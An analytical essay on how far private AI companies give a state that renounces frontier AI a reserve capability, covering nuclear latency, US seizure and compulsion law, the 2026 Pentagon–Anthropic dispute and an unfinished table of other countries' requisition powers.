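# Private AI companies as a reserve of state capability: seizure, compulsion and what AI agreements should count

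## What does it mean to call private AI companies a reserve of state capability?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI of the day and the work of building it. Private companies do most of that work and own most of the computers used for it. A government without a frontier programme may therefore still be able to obtain one, because it can pressure, direct or take over the firms on its territory. If a state promises in an international agreement not to develop frontier AI, the value of that promise, or renunciation, depends partly on what the state could still get from those firms.

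Suppose a mid-sized state signs an AI agreement that covers only government programmes. It closes its national AI laboratory, stops paying for the training of new models and opens the old site to inspectors. It keeps several large private data centres and one strong AI company, whose models are somewhat behind the world's best. Some years later a war looks likely, and the cabinet wants to know how soon the army could have a frontier model. The ministers will look at the company and the data centres, and so will the state's treaty partners, who have to judge how much it gave up. They could overestimate or underestimate what the state kept. The company may be ready to become a government programme, or it may be a business that the government has no legal power to command and does not know how to run.

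### Latency and its nuclear origin

Nuclear strategists have long studied a similar problem, which they call latency. A state is latent if it could fairly quickly produce a capability that it has renounced and does not currently have. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Sagan (2010) framed latency as how quickly a government could develop a nuclear weapon from its present technology if it chose to. He distinguished this from self-sufficiency, which is whether a state could eventually do the whole job without foreign help.

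Measures of nuclear latency produce odd results when they give too little weight to enriched uranium or plutonium, without which nobody can build a bomb. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke scored countries on indicators such as nitric acid production and car assembly, and by their measure Trinidad and Tobago had more nuclear latency in 2001 than North Korea, which tested a bomb five years later. An older study, led by Albert Wohlstetter in 1977, based its estimates of how long states would need to build a bomb on their access to the material. It estimated one year for nine states that already had access, including Japan, four years for fifteen that had a reactor but no separated material, and at least six for everyone else. Sagan thought even these estimates were too simple, because they assumed American levels of competence and a government united behind the project, and he concluded that any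 general measure of latency is likely to be illusory.

Japan remains the standard example. Japanese law confines nuclear work to peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency applies safeguards to all nuclear material in the country, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from the Office for Atomic Energy Policy. Yet at the end of 2025 Japan held about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium. According to JAIF, the country's nuclear industry association, 9.9 tonnes were in Japan and 34.5 tonnes were in Britain and France.

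Companies hold some of this plutonium. Electric utilities announce their own plans for using it, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) then gives its views on those plans. *Separated Plutonium Holdings and Breakdowns at Reactor Facilities, etc* (2025), a table from the Japanese citizens' group CNIC, lists 213 kilograms for Chubu Electric and 205 for Tokyo Electric. Corporate and state stocks have also become harder for outsiders to tell apart. Matsukubo points out in *Reference Material* that the commission now reports the holdings of a company, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, together with those of the state research agency.

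None of this breaks the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which permits civil enrichment. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists Japan, Argentina, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands as latent states with no intention of building weapons. China's military newspaper sees Japan's plutonium as more threatening and counts it as enough for about 5,500 warheads, EurAsian Times (2026) reported.

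Other governments have used latency deliberately. Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* studies states that can build a nuclear bomb but choose not to. Its chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* opens with a Yugoslav general who warned in 1977 that an attack would drive his country to build one. Fuhrmann thinks such threats can work but face serious obstacles, including the difficulty of reassuring other states. Tristan Volpe argues, according to a summary in War on the Rocks, that a state too close to a bomb has trouble convincing others that it will not build one. A state with a strong AI company could have the same trouble even if it never sought the leverage.

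### A proposal to build AI latency on purpose

Some participants in a 2014 workshop at the Wilson Center in Washington regarded nuclear latency as a special case of a wider "strategic latency". Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, apply the idea to AI and recommend it to European governments. They argue that Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, citing an estimate that fully European digital infrastructure would take $300 billion and ten years to build. But if Europe only buys foreign AI, they argue, it will have nothing to fall back on when a supplier cuts it off. They propose a middle course in which Europe would be able to build a "good enough" model rapidly in a crisis.

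The plan has five elements:

- a permanent programme that distils and adapts openly downloadable models (distilling means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one);
- shared computing facilities and high-quality datasets on European soil;
- a pool of people who know every stage of model-building;
- government offices that buy open-source AI and practise switching from one model to another;
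- an agreed trigger for the surge, which they compare to NATO's mutual-defence clause.

Each participating country would also need a national base. For Germany they suggest the Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, and for Britain one or both of two government AI units. For France they suggest Mistral, so at least one country's reserve would be a private company that the state does not own.

Ward-Jackson and McBride want insurance against losing access to American or Chinese models, and they have in mind a model that would fall short of the frontier. From abroad, the preparations would look much like those of a state keeping open a way out of a treaty, though that is not what they are advising. The preparations consist of trained staff, reserved computing power and a rehearsed procedure for turning both to a single project. Ward-Jackson and McBride do not estimate how long the surge would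 take, which is the number needed to apply Sagan's definition and the one a treaty partner would most want.

### What a renunciation leaves untouched

A renunciation is narrow if it binds only government programmes, and territorial if it binds everyone under the state's jurisdiction. How much a state gives up through a narrow renunciation depends on where the work happens, and in most countries with serious AI capability, AI funding is overwhelmingly private. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US government contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Private investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, fourteen times that total. French public contracts for AI came to $320 million over the same twelve years.

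Computing power, or compute, has moved the same way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that companies' share of the capacity in its dataset rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell below 20 percent. Newer Epoch AI estimates, which count chips by owner, show that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The total private share must be higher, because the 71 percent excludes all other cloud companies and all Chinese firms, which together own just over 5 percent according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. These estimates omit some owners, but no plausible correction would show governments holding more compute than companies.

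By making the narrow promise, the mid-sized state therefore gives up a government laboratory and any work that only such a laboratory would do, such as training on military secrets. The company may still go on to develop frontier AI. If it succeeds, the state is arguably closer to the capability it renounced than Japan is to a nuclear bomb, because a company on its soil already has the finished product and the government lacks only control of it.

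A territorial renunciation also stops the company from doing the renounced work. The firm could keep its chips, staff and older models for permitted work, which would leave the state with latency in the proper sense. This is a much larger sacrifice for the state, which gives up the growth of an industry and has to police it. A government could reasonably refuse to make that sacrifice, even though its partners could reasonably insist on it.

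### What the state would be reaching for

Corporate capacity consists of chips, model weights, people and know-how. A single firm does not always have all four, and a government order works very differently on each.

Chips are the easiest to count. Analysts convert them into equivalents of one model, Nvidia's H100, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about 1.7 million, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used about 1.2 million. Both rent almost all of this hardware from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A government that took over either company alone would therefore get very few chips.

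Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips and software can run the model, and anyone with access to the weights can copy them like any other file. The comparison with Japan weakens here because plutonium in a vault keeps its military value for decades, whereas frontier models "depreciate within months", according to Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). A state that seized a model's weights but could not train its successor would hold an asset that was losing value.

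So the case depends on people and know-how. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former member of a frontier laboratory's technical staff, gives a good reason to distinguish the two. Meta hired leading researchers away from rivals with enormous pay packages but, as of early 2026, had still not caught up with the top American laboratories, so some of what makes a team work apparently stays behind when its members leave. Jhallard adds that a rival laboratory can use seized chips at once, has more trouble using another firm's algorithms, and cannot receive unwritten knowledge by transfer at all.

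The reachable share is the fraction of corporate capacity that the state could actually use after an order. Conversion time is the time between the decision to take over that capacity and the state having a working frontier model. Sagan's criticism of the nuclear datasets applies to both quantities. A country can have thousands of programmers and a busy technology sector and still lack the one input that limits how quickly it can get a frontier model working. For the mid-sized state, that input is probably chips or know-how, since it can download reasonably good weights from abroad.

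### The ladder of control

Governments can reach for corporate capacity in several ways, which run roughly as follows from least to most formal control.

1. Informal pressure. Officials ask, and the firm agrees because it needs permits, contracts or goodwill. American AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access to their new models, although no law requires it, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*.
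2. Priority order. The firm must serve the government's contract before all others. In the United States the Defense Production Act of 1950 is the usual basis. The government gets to the head of the queue for something the firm can already supply.
3. Compelled contract. The firm must accept work or terms that it has refused. In February 2026 the US Department of War threatened to use the same act to change Anthropic's terms of service. It ended by designating the company a supply-chain risk, as jhallard recounts.
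4. Temporary seizure. The state runs the firm or plant for a time, and the owners keep their title. A government can also requisition a single asset, such as a data centre, usually with compensation.
5. Taking of controlling shares. The state acquires enough votes to choose the board, while other investors may stay. A small stake does not do this. OpenAI has reportedly floated the idea that leading AI companies give the US government 5 percent each, as described by Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, and 5 percent would bring income but little command.
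6. Nationalization. Ownership of the firm passes to the state. Schneier on Security favours this for OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail in the financial markets, and would turn them into national laboratories under democratic control.

Compulsion means any legal order that makes a firm act, stop or hand something over, and on the ladder it starts with the priority order. Informal pressure and buying shares from willing sellers are not compulsion, because neither involves an order. The ladder ranks measures by how much control they give the state, not by their results. A company that keeps its managers and fills a priority order might well give the army a better model, and sooner, than it would after a change of owner.

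### Control by steps

*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng, 2024) argues that the US government is unlikely, for legal, political and practical reasons, to gather all frontier AI work into one state programme, as others had predicted in forecasting a new Manhattan Project. Several leading laboratories belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, and officials credit private competition with America's lead. Above all, the government can get most of what it wants without full ownership, through inspections, security clearances, limits on customers and seats on boards. Cheng expected it to add such measures one at a time as its security worries grew, and to keep full ownership as a last resort.

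The Cairo Review describes a progression from visibility (reporting and testing), through conditional permission for training or release, to operational integration with defence and intelligence agencies, and finally to outright nationalization. Events up to mid-2026 mostly fit this progression. A 2023 US executive order made developers of powerful models share safety-test results. A 2026 order set up a voluntary 30-day channel for officials to examine new models before release, and the government also directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5. None of these steps changed who owned the companies. In China, The Cairo Review argues, the state has so many other ways to steer companies that it has even less need to seize them.

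Some people doubt that the restraint will last. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, head of the defence-software company Palantir, has been warning other technology executives that nationalization is coming. The disagreement arises partly because people use "nationalization" to mean different things. The R Street Institute, which opposes all of these schemes, uses "soft" nationalization for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, while Cheng's use of the term extends to reporting rules of a kind that many ordinary industries already follow.

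The larger weakness in the argument for gradual control is that its evidence comes from the United States in peacetime. Cheng and The Cairo Review both accept that a severe enough shock could lead to outright seizure. Cheng's point about size is also weaker in the mid-sized state, where the government would be taking over a single company that it could perhaps afford. But if the takeover went badly, the state would have no second company to turn to.

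If control does grow by steps, treaty partners who watch for a nationalization decree will be watching for the wrong event. By the time of a crisis, the company's engineers may already have clearances, its models may already run on military networks, and conversion time may have fallen considerably without any single decision to shorten it. An honest government faces a difficulty, because a territorial renunciation requires some of the same measures. To prove that its company has stopped frontier work, the state needs inspectors in the building, a register of chips and a say over large training runs, all of which also make the company easier to take over.

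## What can United States law make an AI company do?

Most of the leading frontier AI companies are American, and during 2026 the US government tried three legal routes to make one of them, Anthropic, do what it wanted. The United States therefore has an unusually full public record of a state trying to use a private company's capabilities. The law it used is not well suited to this purpose. Congress wrote the main statute with steel and copper in mind, let the accompanying power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and has never made clear whether an official can order a company to train a model.

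### Priority orders, compelled contracts and allocation

The main statute is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. Three of its parts, or titles, remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title III lets the government offer companies loans, purchases and subsidies. This power is substantial, since the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027, but companies can refuse the money. Title VII includes a power to gather information, which the Biden administration used in 2023 to order AI developers to report on their training runs and safety tests. Title I lets the president give companies orders.

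The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates two powers within Title I of the act. One is to place priority orders, which officials call "rated" orders. The firm generally has ten or fifteen working days to accept or reject the order, depending on the rating. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so an order to an AI company could reach the cloud company that rents it chips. The act protects the firm from customers who sue over the resulting delays. Wilfully disobeying is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

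Agencies regularly use this power, including for software and IT services, and its legality is well established. They are still writing rules for it. In December 2026 the Department of the Interior issued procedures for rated and allocation orders for energy (Headwaters Wire, *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures*, 2026). Such orders could in principle affect which data centres get the large amounts of electricity they need.

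The other power goes much further, allowing the president to require any capable person or firm to accept and perform a contract, and to allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. Presidents Trump and Biden used it during the coronavirus pandemic to direct supplies of vaccines, tests and medical goods. Otherwise, the government has made very little use of allocation since the 1950s, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, whose work Rozenshtein draws on.

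The act also sets a condition on controlling a material's general distribution in the marketplace. The president must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the military cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. An order to one company for one model might well not require these findings.

Companies have some right to refuse rated orders. Under the Commerce Department's rule, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c), a company may reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. If the army ordered a model for choosing targets from a company that had never made one, the company could cite this rule. The executive branch can remove the exemption, however, and the company would then have to rely on the Defense Production Act itself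 for grounds to refuse.

Lawyers disagree about whether the act can make a company accept contracts for products it does not ordinarily make. Government agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have taken the view that it can. Baker argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly, and did not. The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine helps his case, because it makes judges sceptical when an agency finds a vast power in ambiguous wording. The Court recently relied on it to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. But the DPA is openly a statute for directing the economy, and Congress plainly meant to authorise some compulsion. Rozenshtein concludes that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products.

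Some parts of a company's capacity would therefore be easier for the government to get than others. Computing time is probably the easiest. Cloud companies already sell it, so a rated order for a very large block would still be an order for an ordinary product. Access to a finished model is nearly as easy if the government accepts the seller's usual terms. A copy of the weights is harder to get, because companies such as Anthropic sell the use of their best models but keep the weights. A new training run to the army's specification is harder still, and Title I gives the government no power to conscript the engineers needed for it. A government without its own programme could thus obtain computing time under fairly settled law, but would have to bargain or litigate for most of the rest.

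All of this depends on a statute that Congress renews for limited periods. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A stopgap law passed that month extended them to 11 December, and Title I will end that day unless Congress acts again. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gives the same date for another security law that Congress has extended with a stopgap.

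A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031 and narrow Title I so that the president could use the priority power only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service. The new limit could matter a good deal in a peacetime dispute over contract terms, but it would matter much less in the sort of crisis that worries treaty partners, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

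### The seizure power that lapsed

The DPA's original Title II let the president requisition equipment, supplies and facilities needed for national defence and pay compensation for them. President Truman did not use it when he seized most of the country's steel industry in 1952, and Congress let it expire the following year.

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer called on the steel companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief rather than on Title II, whose procedure the government's lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the emergency.

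The Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to take the steel mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to him. The owners got their mills back eight weeks after the seizure, and the workers went on strike.

Judges now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against Congress's will. In 1947 Congress had considered and decided against letting the government seize plants in labour disputes, which left Truman in the weakest position. If a president seized an AI company without a statute, opponents would probably argue that the lapse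 of Title II had the same effect. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because letting a temporary law expire is less clear evidence of Congress's will than rejecting a proposal.

One seizure power that survives is section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, now 50 U.S.C. § 3816, which covers articles and materials whose procurement Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. The president can order them from any firm able to produce them, and can take immediate possession of the plant, mine or other facility of a firm that refuses. Congress was thinking of factories, as in the plant seizures of the world wars. It is unclear whether a model counts as an "article", and a general-purpose model with a huge civilian market is hard to describe as procured exclusively for the armed forces. The government would have a better case if Congress had first paid for a specifically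 military model.

*Youngstown* also restrains presidents far more than it restrains Congress. If majorities in both houses wanted the government to take over a frontier company, they could pass a new Title II.

### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, but otherwise does little to limit what the government can take. Porcaro (2026) points out in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that it can take land, patents, copyrights and company shares.

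The usual measure of compensation is market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts consider what the owner lost rather than what the government gained, so a model's special usefulness to the army would not by itself raise the amount. The government can take the property first and leave the owner to sue for the money, so compensation law greatly affects what a seizure costs but has very little effect on how quickly it can happen.

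AI assets fit these rules imperfectly. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment, and AI companies guard their weights and training methods as trade secrets. But if officials copied the weights and left the company's own copy in place, the company could still sell access to its model. Its loss would depend on whether the government's copy leaked or competed with its own, and the judge might be valuing a model that was obsolete by the time of the trial.

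### Taking only the controlling shares

Buying an entire frontier company would strain any defence budget. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its planned stock-market flotation, about 46 times the Pentagon's DPA request for 2027. Porcaro argues that the government might be able to take control for much less.

He begins with an imaginary company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51 percent for $102 million and, as majority owner, hire and fire the directors. Control costs about half the full price in this example because each share carries the same vote and the same claim on the company's value.

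Many technology companies separate voting control from economic ownership. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's stock but controls 61 percent of the votes. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI holds 26 percent of the company's stock and appoints the entire board. Anthropic's planned structure goes further, with two controlling shares that carry no claim to the company's economic value. A trust would hold a single "Class T" share with the right to appoint most of the directors, and a "Founder LLC" would hold a single "Class F" share with 50.1 percent of the voting power.

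A government that took these two shares would in effect run Anthropic. Porcaro thinks a court would award some compensation for them, because control has value, but perhaps far less than $1.4 trillion. The ordinary shareholders, who would still own nearly all the economic value, might have a weak claim. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are already allowed to put its stated purpose ahead of maximising returns, and it warns investors in its filing that the trust could act against their financial interests.

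Some existing law supports him. If courts look at what the owner lost, the trust and the founders cannot claim lost dividends, because their shares pay none. The 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG is also a discouraging precedent for shareholders. The government took 79.9 percent of AIG's equity as a condition of an $85 billion loan, and a large shareholder, Starr International, sued. A trial judge found in 2015 that the government had exceeded its powers, but awarded Starr nothing. In 2017 an appeals court held that the claim belonged to AIG and that Starr could not bring it. But AIG's board had agreed to the deal, so the case is a weak guide to how courts would treat an outright seizure.

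The size of the discount is much less certain. Nobody trades the two shares, so they have no market price, and Porcaro does not estimate one. If a court valued them at only 2 percent of the target valuation, they would cost $28 billion, nearly as much as the Pentagon's DPA request. A court might also decide that the government had in effect taken the whole company. Technology companies' charters often convert founders' special shares into ordinary ones when they change hands. If a clause like that applied to a seizure, the government might acquire very little.

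A more basic problem is that payment does not make a seizure lawful if the president had no power to carry it out, and *Youngstown* would apply to two shares as much as to a steel mill. Porcaro accepts that shareholders could raise this objection, that engineers might leave and that a judge might be sceptical of such a new method. His argument is most convincing as an estimate of how cheap a seizure could become once Congress had approved it. A new board could then order the company to hand over its weights the same day, although it could not make the research staff stay. Treaty partners should at least not assume that a trillion-dollar valuation puts a company out of its government's reach.

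### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted this change by that Friday.

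Rozenshtein, who later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, wrote the next day that the legality of an order would depend on what the government demanded. If it demanded Claude as it stood but without the contractual restrictions, officials could argue that the product was the same, with the same weights and abilities, and that only the conditions of sale had changed. Anthropic could answer that Claude without usage limits was a product it didn't offer to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the act's broad language about allocating services on any conditions arguably favoured the government, though neither side was certain to win.

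Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove safety restrictions from the model itself would be a much larger demand, because a retrained model looks far more like a new product. The act's text gives the government some support, since its definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. But in a similar dispute in 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute that fills gaps in other laws, so the government would have a stronger legal basis under the DPA. An order to retrain would also face a free-speech objection. The courts have not settled whether decisions about training are editorial choices, but if they are, the order would make a company express values it rejects.

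No judge had to answer these questions. On 27 February, the day of the deadline, President Trump and Hegseth instead told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin recounts these steps in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) and calls the administrative record behind them "slim". On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

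The designation, which treated Claude as a danger to be removed, is hard to reconcile with the earlier threat of a DPA order, which would have treated it as essential to national defence. The Pentagon held both positions for a time. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

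Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The courts reached opposite results.

| Statute | Court | Early ruling | Main ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in San Francisco | 26 March: Judge Lin blocks the government's measures for the time being | 27 August: Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | 8 April: the judges refuse to suspend the designation | 25 September: the judges uphold it, 2–1 |

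Lin's March order restored the position as it stood before 27 February and left the government free to take any lawful action that had been open to it then, in a passage quoted by WFMD. In April the appeals judges found that the balance favoured the government. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

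In August Lin granted Anthropic judgment on all but one of its claims. She found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation and rested on an "empty invocation of national security", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

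The statute at issue in the September ruling defines a supply-chain risk in terms of sabotage, manipulation and denial of service. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile actors, but Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague held that the test was what Anthropic does, whatever its motive. They accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

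On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can meanwhile keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Lin's ruling prevents the Pentagon from telling contractors to drop Anthropic altogether.

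The designation never obliged Anthropic to change its model or hand anything over, so it was not compulsion in the strict sense. It did make refusal expensive, and Anthropic told the courts that it had lost billions of dollars in business. If the September ruling stands, the government can lawfully penalise a supplier that insists on its own conditions. Rozenshtein had suggested in February that a credible threat might be enough to change a company's behaviour, and other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. But the campaign failed as a way of acquiring capability, because Anthropic held to its terms through the threat and the designation, and the Pentagon lost access to a model it had been using in military operations.

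### The June order to cut off access

The government's other intervention had a very different result. Shortly after Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop giving foreign nationals access to them. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, was for a limited group of institutions working on cybersecurity.

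The order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. To be sure of complying, the company took a product used by hundreds of millions of people off the market in less than seven hours, disabling both models for all its customers, including Americans. It announced this the same day.

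The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, by which the department tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

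The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's account in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic complied with the order, although it thought the finding far too minor to justify a recall. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique turned up a few simple, previously known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too.

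Commerce relaxed the order in stages. In late June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure (around 100, according to press accounts), but kept Fable 5 restricted, Fortune reported. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to the company bears that date, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick also wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic confirmed the news the same day and said it would begin restoring access on 1 July, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces.

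The government got a commitment from Anthropic in return. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that over the same period officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

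### Stopping work and commanding it

In 2026, the government's order to stop worked at once, even though the company disagreed with it. The government has not tested whether it can order a company to build something new, because it dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act before issuing such an order.

There are practical and legal reasons to expect this difference to last. A few employees can switch off a model that runs on servers the company controls, and anyone with an account can check that they have done it. Training a new model takes many skilled people and a long series of judgements. If the result is mediocre, officials would struggle to tell whether the company had held back or simply failed. Congress also expressly gave the Commerce Department power to require export licences, whereas the power to demand a new product has to be inferred from the Defense Production Act.

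But the June order is a single case, and it ended in an agreement, so no court ruled on whether it was lawful. It would also have achieved little against a model whose weights the public had already downloaded. Because it was an export control, it did not forbid Anthropic's American researchers to go on training models, and it shut out American customers only because the company chose the safest way to comply. If the United States promised a territorial renunciation, it would have to stop that training. It would probably need a new statute to do so, even though the June order makes it look as if the government already has the power.

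A government can also use its power to stop a company as leverage to get work from it. Anthropic made security commitments while its newest models were under restriction. In a graver crisis, officials could offer to lift such a restriction in exchange for a copy of the weights or a military version of the model, and the company might agree without anyone invoking the DPA. To outsiders, the deal would look like a voluntary contract. This route seems more likely to succeed than a direct order to build, at least with a company that depends on commercial revenue, though nobody has tried it on that scale.

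Courts could intervene quickly. Rozenshtein expected a company facing a DPA order to comply under protest, because defiance carries criminal penalties, and to seek a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after it sued. The D.C. Circuit, however, took 200 days to decide and left the designation in force throughout, a long time for an asset that loses its value within months. Its judges gave the ongoing military conflict as a reason not to interfere. A treaty partner would have to expect courts to defer to the government at least as much in a crisis serious enough for it to seek a frontier model.

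## What powers over companies do other states hold?

The first country to renounce frontier AI seems more likely to resemble the mid-sized state in the opening example, with one strong AI company or a few large data centres, than to be the United States. On paper, several such states have wider powers of requisition than the American president. France can requisition any goods or services by a decree of its council of ministers. In an emergency, British ministers can confiscate property without paying for it. But governments have hardly ever used these powers, and legislators wrote most of them with lorries, buildings and fuel in mind.

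### The main statutes

The table covers the general powers of requisition and direction in six countries and the European Union, and two British laws about steel that later became important. "None known" in the last column does not mean "never", because governments do not publish every order.

| Law | Trigger | What the state may take or demand | Who decides | Compensation | Last use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
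| UK: Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | An emergency, including war, that has begun or is about to | Any property; firms can also be made to act | The monarch in Council or a senior minister; Parliament must then approve | "With or without", subject to human rights law | Never |
| UK: Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | Steelmaking assets in England idle or at risk, and a public interest in using them | Control of the assets, management decisions, information; not ownership | Business secretary | Discretionary | British Steel, from April 2025 |
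| UK: Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 | Public interest | Shares, property, rights and liabilities | Business secretary, by regulations | Independent valuer; may be nil | British Steel, July 2026 |
| France: Code de la défense, as amended in 2023 | Present or foreseeable threat to the nation's essential activities, people, territory or institutions | Persons, firms, all goods and services | Council of ministers, by decree | Direct and certain material loss | None known since the reform |
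| Germany: Bundesleistungsgesetz | Defence, danger to the constitutional order, duties to allied forces | Movable things, land, buildings, some services such as repair and transport | Authorities named by the federal government | Broadly the usual market payment | None known in a crisis |
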